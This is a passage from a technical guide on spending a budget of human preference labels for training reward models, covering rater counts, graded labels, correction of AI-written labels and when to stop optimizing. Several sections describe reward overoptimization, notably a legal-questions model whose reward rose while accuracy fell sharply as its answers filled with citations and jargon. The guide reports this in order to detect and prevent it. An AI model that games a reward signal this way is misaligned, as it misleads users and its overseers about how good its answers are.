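| 1 | 62% | 58% |
| 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | 65% |
| 10 | 88% | 57% |

The two rates differ from the start, so a gap between them is not enough reason to stop. Even in the best-of-16 example, where more optimization always helped, the score rose twice as fast as quality. The warning sign is the change between a KL divergence of 3 and 6, where the prediction rises by nine points and the human win rate by only one. Each human figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the policy at 6 may be no better than the one at 3. The developer should keep the policy at 3 unless a direct comparison shows a clear gain from the later one.

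Picking the stage with the highest human win rate is also a small best-of-n selection, so the winning rate is likely to be partly luck. A fresh set of comparisons for the chosen policy gives a fairer estimate and costs little compared with training data. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one model on 805 prompts, with a margin of error of about three and a half points.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early the two measures can separate. Its researchers trained a model on legal questions and checked it against known answers for 84 held-out examples:

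| Training step | Reward score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

The drop between steps 15 and 30 is only five examples and could be chance. By step 45 the model had lost 14 correct answers while its reward had risen sharply, which was reason enough to stop, but the run continued to step 476. On a larger set of 320 examples, the finished model was 43 percentage points less accurate than before training, although its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, so a limit on it would probably not have caught the problem.

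To train past the stopping point, a developer can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the gain that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts for reinforcement learning. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from ten to eleven adds only about 0.10βd. Ordinary noise also reduces the gain from the start, and new rounds don't recover this loss, which the formula includes in α.

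A developer can't detect a bias by collecting fresh labels if the new raters share it with the old ones. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and after 40 steps of PPO on their labels, the average answer had grown from 278 to 683 characters. Some of the rise in the human win rate may therefore have come from length alone. To check this, a developer can compare win rates among pairs of similar length and have experts verify the facts in a sample of the longer answers.

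## Spending a fixed budget of human judgement

Whatever the raters' biases, a developer has to decide how to spend a limited budget for labels. The money can pay for more raters, more pairs, better raters, more detailed answers from each rater, or human checks on labels that an AI model writes. These options address different problems:

| Option | Random noise | Systematic error | Bits | Main cost |
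|---|---|---|---|---|
| More raters per pair | Falls on those pairs | No change | Fewer than from new pairs | A full reading for every label |
| More pairs | Averages out across pairs | No change | Most, if the pairs are varied | New prompts and answers |
| Screened or expert raters | Falls | Falls only where they don't share the error | More per label | Tests and higher pay |
| Graded preferences | Easier to allow for | No change | Somewhat more per label | A moment per label |
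| Rankings | No change | No change | More per answer read | Sorting time, fatigue |
| Written reasons | Some slips come to light | Easier to find | Potentially many, but hard to use | Writing time |
| Choosing which pairs to label | No change | No change | More per label | Computing; the sample is no longer random |
| AI-written labels | Usually low | Adds the AI model's own | Many, partly about the wrong target | Very little |
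| AI labels with a human correction | Depends on the human sample | The AI model's falls, the raters' stays | More, if the AI model often matches people | Human labels on a random sample |
| AI help for raters | Falls | Falls or rises | More per label | Slower work |

### More raters or more pairs

Suppose raters independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. By the formula for bits per comparison, one label carries 0.19 bits, so three labels on separate pairs carry 0.57. Three labels on the same pair carry an average of 0.45 bits, because they partly repeat the same information. The raters agree unanimously 44% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 96% of cases. When they split two to one, the majority is right 75% of the time, so the developer knows no more than after a single label.

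If the dataset records only the majority's choice, a 3–0 vote looks the same as a 2–1 vote, and the three labels together carry only 0.37 bits. A developer who buys three votes per pair and keeps only the winner gets about a third less information than the same money could have bought.

New pairs also cost money, especially if experts write the prompts. When a new prompt and its two answers cost more than about a third as much as a label, two labels per pair provide more bits of information per dollar than one.

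Labelling the same pair repeatedly to measure how strongly people prefer one answer uses up a budget quickly. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated how many labels it takes to estimate a pair's win rate to within ten percentage points. For win rates between 30% and 70%, it takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the win rate and the confidence required. At 97 labels per pair, a budget of 30,000 labels covers only 309 pairs.

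Repeated labels are still worth buying to measure noise, because one label per pair can't reveal disagreement. They also make sense when pairs are scarce, for example if a hospital can share only 300 real conversations.

Test sets also benefit from several labels per pair. If raters are right 75% of the time, a perfect reward model matches 75% of single labels but 90% of five-rater majority votes. The developer can stop collecting votes on a pair as soon as three raters agree, since later votes can't change the majority. That takes 3.8 labels per pair on average instead of five. But stopping early distorts the vote counts, so the developer has to measure the agreement rate on other pairs.

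### Paying for better raters

Compared with a label that is right 75% of the time, one that is right 84% of the time carries nearly twice as many bits of information, and one that is right 90% of the time carries 2.8 times as many. If only the number of bits mattered, a developer could pay raters in those proportions.

Screening raters can cost little compared with the labels they go on to produce. Suppose each applicant answers 50 paid test questions and one in three passes. The developer then pays for 150 test answers per rater hired, which adds 15% to the cost of 1,000 labels from that rater. But for someone who is right 75% of the time, a 50-question test has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it can remove careless applicants but can't rank the rest.

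The answer key of a screening test matters as much as the test's length. If the key reflects the developer's taste, the test selects people who share that taste, including any bias in it. Questions with demonstrable answers avoid this problem. Screening also doesn't necessarily raise agreement, as the InstructGPT figures show.

Experts reduce systematic error only where their knowledge helps. A doctor will notice a wrong dose that other raters would accept, but may be just as easily impressed as they are by a long answer.

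### Getting more from each reading

When answers are long, raters spend most of their time reading, so asking them how much better the winner is takes little extra time. Suppose a rater is right 75% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when they choose "much better" and 60% when they choose "slightly better". If they use each grade half the time, a graded label gives an average of 0.28 bits of information about which answer is better, compared with 0.19 bits for a label that only names the winner.

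Developers who train reward models on those grades have often decided by hand how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the model learn cut-offs along with the scores. The cut-offs divide the possible gaps between a pair's two scores into intervals, one per grade, and training makes each pair's gap likely to fall in the interval for the grade the rater chose.

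In one comparison on RewardBench, this method made 282 errors and the plain Bradley-Terry loss made 433. Its advantage over other methods that use grades was less consistent. It had the best average score in seven of twelve combinations of benchmark, dataset and starting model. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller than with the plain loss. This is hard to interpret because a model that gives smaller scores to everything also has smaller gaps when it is wrong.

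Ranking four answers settles six pairwise comparisons at once. Only 24 orders are possible, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with up to six bits from six independent comparisons.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured whether such questions save time. Their task was much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers: a program had to learn whether words have positive or negative connotations. They compared three kinds of query, each with words that an algorithm chose to be informative:

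| Query | Most bits per query | Seconds per query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The paper's table lists about 4.3 bits for the ranking query, but its formula gives log₂(5!), or 6.9. The total times are the product of the two columns before them. Ranking needed less than half as many queries as picking one word but took slightly longer overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore recommend choosing queries by bits per second, and estimate that ranking ten words at a time would be most efficient with their interface.

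The response times came from real people, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking, but the answers were simulated. The researchers drew a score for each word from existing crowd ratings and sorted the words by score, so the answers don't include the mistakes people make when they get tired or lose track of the list.

The results could also differ for long answers. Suppose reading an answer takes a minute and deciding takes a few seconds. Comparing two answers then takes about two minutes and yields at most one bit. Picking the best of four takes about four minutes and yields at most two bits, which is the same maximum rate. Ranking all four takes slightly more than four minutes and yields up to 4.6 bits, if the rater can keep four long answers in mind.

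Written reasons can supply information that choices leave out. When the PRISM user preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president, the reason could have been correctness, length or caution. If these were equally likely, a user who honestly named one of them would provide log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about what they value.

But writing reasons takes time, and the Bradley-Terry loss can't use them. So reasons seem most useful on a few hundred pairs, where a developer can read them to find unclear instructions and suspicious habits.

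### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A label is most useful when it would settle a disagreement between plausible reward models. Suppose a developer trains two reward models on different halves of the data. For one pair of answers, both models give answer A a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, one model gives answer A a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the second pair's label would help show which model is right.

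The expected information is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. It is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the second.

When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues chose words this way, the number of single-word labels needed for 75% accuracy fell from more than 2,000 to about 1,300, and the number of rankings fell from 315 to fewer than 200. The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported with simulated raters also came partly from choosing uncertain pairs.

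Lin and colleagues instead recommend training a first reward model on all the data, then keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps and training again on those. To check that large gaps indicate reliable labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times for more than half the pairs and matched 83% of the original labels.

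They report better policies and higher "calibrated accuracy" after this filtering. But calibrated accuracy is the average win probability that the reward model predicts, so it rises whenever score gaps widen, even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly. Their method also relies on the first model's score gaps, which are largest where that model is confident, whether or not it is right.

The best pairs for learning how much raters value a feature are between the closest and the easiest. If a feature produces a score gap of d and the better answer wins with probability p, the Fisher information about that feature's weight is proportional to d²p(1 − p). This expression peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. It falls to 0.20 for a gap of 1 (a 73% win rate) and 0.17 for a gap of 5 (a 99% win rate).

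Pairs selected by any such rule are no longer a random sample. Agreement and error rates measured on them don't apply to the full dataset, so a developer who selects pairs also needs some randomly chosen ones to estimate those rates.

### Correcting AI-written labels with a human sample

An AI model can label 100,000 pairs for a small fraction of what human raters would cost. Its labels are usually consistent, but they reflect its own preferences, and repeating the labelling doesn't change those preferences. Researchers can have people label a small sample of the pairs, measure how far the model's labels differ from the human ones, and subtract the difference.

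Suppose an AI model judges 20,000 pairs of answers and picks the longer answer in 65% of them. Raters judge a random 500 of the same pairs. On those 500, the model picks the longer answer 64% of the time and the raters pick it 55% of the time. The model's rate is nine points higher than the raters', so the corrected estimate of how often raters would pick the longer answer across all the pairs is 65 − 9, or 56%.

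How much the AI labels help depends on how often they match the raters' labels. If the two disagree on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 2.8 points, which would otherwise take about 1,300 human labels. If they disagree on 25%, the margin is about 4.4 points, the same as the 500 human labels give without the 20,000 AI labels. Even a perfect labeller would disagree that often with raters who are right 75% of the time.

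Giving the AI labels less weight recovers some of their value:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on all pairs − AI average on the human-labelled pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the full subtraction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI labels. In the case with 25% disagreement, a λ of about 0.5 makes the 500 human labels worth about 650.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the full subtraction to direct preference optimization. The method calculates the training loss on the AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts the average amount by which AI labels change the loss on pairs that people have also labelled. If the AI-labelled and human-labelled answers come from different models, the method also reweights the human-labelled pairs. A developer can avoid that step by drawing the human sample at random from the AI-labelled pairs.

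They tested the method on dialogue with two kinds of imperfect labels. The table compares the trained models' win rates when the mixed labels were used as they were, when the method corrected them, and when every label was a good one:

| Source of the imperfect labels | Mixed labels | Corrected labels | All good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips of 40% of human labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
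| A small language model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first result provides little evidence about bias, because the flips were random. Under the (1 − 2e)² rule, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped carries only 4% as much information as an error-free one. The true labels covered a fifth of the pairs, so they supplied about 86% of the useful information. Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with training on that fifth alone, so the AI labels may have contributed very little.

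The second test is closer to real use, but no people took part. A language model with 30 billion parameters stood in for the raters, and one with 1.7 billion supplied the imperfect labels. The two models' labels matched on 62% of pairs. The larger model also judged the results.

Every unbiased correction of this kind also has a limit. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that its random error can't fall below a floor set by the number of human labels, except when the AI labels track the human ones perfectly. With very few human labels, a full correction can add more random error than the bias it removes. They therefore apply only part of it. When AI labels are plentiful, the best strength is:

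strength = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the AI model's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S is the variance in the human labels that the AI labels don't explain. Frankel and colleagues derive this for the updates to a model during training, but the same arithmetic works for the win rate above. There B is 0.09, and S is 0.19 when the AI model and the raters disagree on 25% of pairs:

| Human labels | Best strength | Typical error, no correction | Typical error, full correction | Typical error, best strength |
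|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 9.0 points | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
| 500 | 96% | 9.0 points | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

Partial correction helps most when human labels are scarce, but it leaves some of the AI model's bias in place. The developer must also estimate B from the same few labels. In this example, buying 480 more human labels reduces the error far more than choosing the best strength. In experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, Frankel and colleagues adjust the strength automatically during training and report better results than earlier correction methods.

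### How Skywork combined raters and AI labellers

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide AI labellers rather than to correct their average error. This produced the 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 92.8% on RM-Bench. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

1. Raters checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code.
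2. Several language models labelled other pairs. Their prompts included similar pairs that raters had already checked.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones.
4. For each pair that the reward model got wrong, they searched the unlabelled pool for up to eight similar pairs. They retrieved fewer for pairs that it got right, depending on its confidence. These went into the next round.

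In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions of public pairs without further human work. The researchers kept 26 million of the 40 million total pairs.

They tested each part of this process separately in the first round, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Using language models to filter extra pairs raised the score by only 0.1 points, while using raters raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs increased the gain from their filtering by 0.9 points.

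In another test, the same raters worked with different amounts of help:

| What raters could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking protocol | 3.2 |

Each row used a different set of pairs, and before the test, reward models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be. Most of the benchmarks have fixed correct answers, where searching and running code help most, so the gain would probably be smaller on questions of taste. The comparison also doesn't adjust for rater time, and checking facts takes longer than reading two answers.

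Adding more data helped much less without this checking. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the final average from 85.8 to 88.6. In Yeh and Li's experiments, reversing labels mostly did harm, so the Skywork filters were apparently better at finding wrong labels.

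### When raters and the AI labeller miss the same error

Correcting an AI labeller with a sample of human labels brings its labels closer to the raters' labels, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose careful judgement would favour the longer answer 45% of the time, raters favour it 55% of the time and the AI model favours it 65% of the time. A perfect correction brings the estimate down to 55%, so the longer answer still wrongly comes out ahead. If the AI model had also favoured the longer answer 55% of the time, comparing it with the human sample would not have revealed the bias they shared.

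AI help can create this kind of shared error. Raters who read an AI model's verdict before deciding may adopt its mistakes. They then agree more with each other and with the AI model, even though their labels have got worse. A developer can detect this by giving raters questions with known answers, some with AI advice and some without, and comparing their accuracy on the questions the AI model gets wrong. Help that raises overall accuracy from 75% to 85% may still lower it on those questions.

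The form of the help also matters, because a rater can verify a link to a source or the output of a program, while a fluent paragraph explaining why answer A is better may persuade them without giving them anything to check. Since advice can sway raters in this way, they should record a first choice before they see any, so that the developer keeps some independent judgements.

If raters can't check an answer even with tools, extra comparisons mostly measure how convincing it looks. The developer can instead pay a specialist, divide the task into steps that people can check, or replace the comparison with a test that a program can run. If none of these is possible, leaving those pairs of answers out is better than training on raters' confident guesses.

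### A plan for 30,000 labels

Suppose a developer is training a general chat assistant and can afford 30,000 ordinary labels. An expert label costs as much as three ordinary ones. Prompts and automatic checks already handle whatever they can, so the budget is for the remaining questions of judgement. One reasonable division is:

| Purpose | What to buy | Cost in ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 500 random pairs, four raters each | 2,000 |
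| Consistency check | 500 pilot judgements repeated after a week | 500 |
| Test set | 1,000 random pairs, up to five raters each | 4,000 |
| Expert audit | 1,000 random training pairs, one expert each | 3,000 |
| Random training pairs | 8,000 pairs, one graded label each | 8,000 |
| Selected training pairs | 8,000 pairs, one graded label each, in four rounds | 8,000 |
| Policy checks | 400 comparisons at each of four stages, plus 400 on the chosen policy | 2,000 |
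| Reserve | Whatever the pilot and the audit show is needed | 2,500 |

The **pilot and consistency check** come first because their results can change the rest of the plan. Four raters per pair are enough to start estimating the accuracy ceiling. If 40 candidates judge 50 pairs each, the pilot can also be used to screen them. The repeated judgements show how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency.

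Majority votes make the test labels more reliable, and a test set of 1,000 pairs gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points for a model that scores 80%. Collecting labels for each pair only until three raters agree should keep the total to about 4,000. Ideally, these raters don't also label training pairs.

The **expert audit** is the only item designed to find errors that ordinary raters share. Experts judge the pairs without seeing the earlier labels or any AI advice. If the shorter answer is better in 200 of the pairs and ordinary raters mislabel 40% of those, the audit can estimate that error rate to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to correct the training loss.

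Each training pair gets one label because labelling a new pair adds more information than labelling the same pair again. With raters who are right 75% of the time, 16,000 single labels carry up to 3,000 bits, while three votes on each of 5,333 pairs carry 2,400. Grades add more information for little extra effort. Rankings could replace some comparisons if a trial shows that raters can sort four answers without losing accuracy.

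The developer chooses half the pairs, 8,000, at random because correcting an AI labeller requires an unbiased sample. An AI model can label those same pairs and another 100,000 outside the human budget. The developer should keep the AI labels only if they improve the reward model on the human test set. The other half of the human budget goes to pairs of the latest policy's answers on which separately trained reward models disagree. Working in four rounds keeps the pairs relevant as the policy changes.

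Comparing the policy with the starting model at four stages of training shows when to stop, and the last 400 comparisons give a fresh estimate of the chosen policy's performance.

If raters contradict their own earlier choices almost as often as they contradict each other, the developer should spend the reserve budget on clearer instructions and better screening. If the experts find errors in a consistent direction, the developer should pay for more expert labels on the kinds of pairs affected. If raters are consistent and the experts find few errors, but raters still disagree with each other, the developer should use the reserve to ask them for their reasons and test a third answer that might suit both sides.
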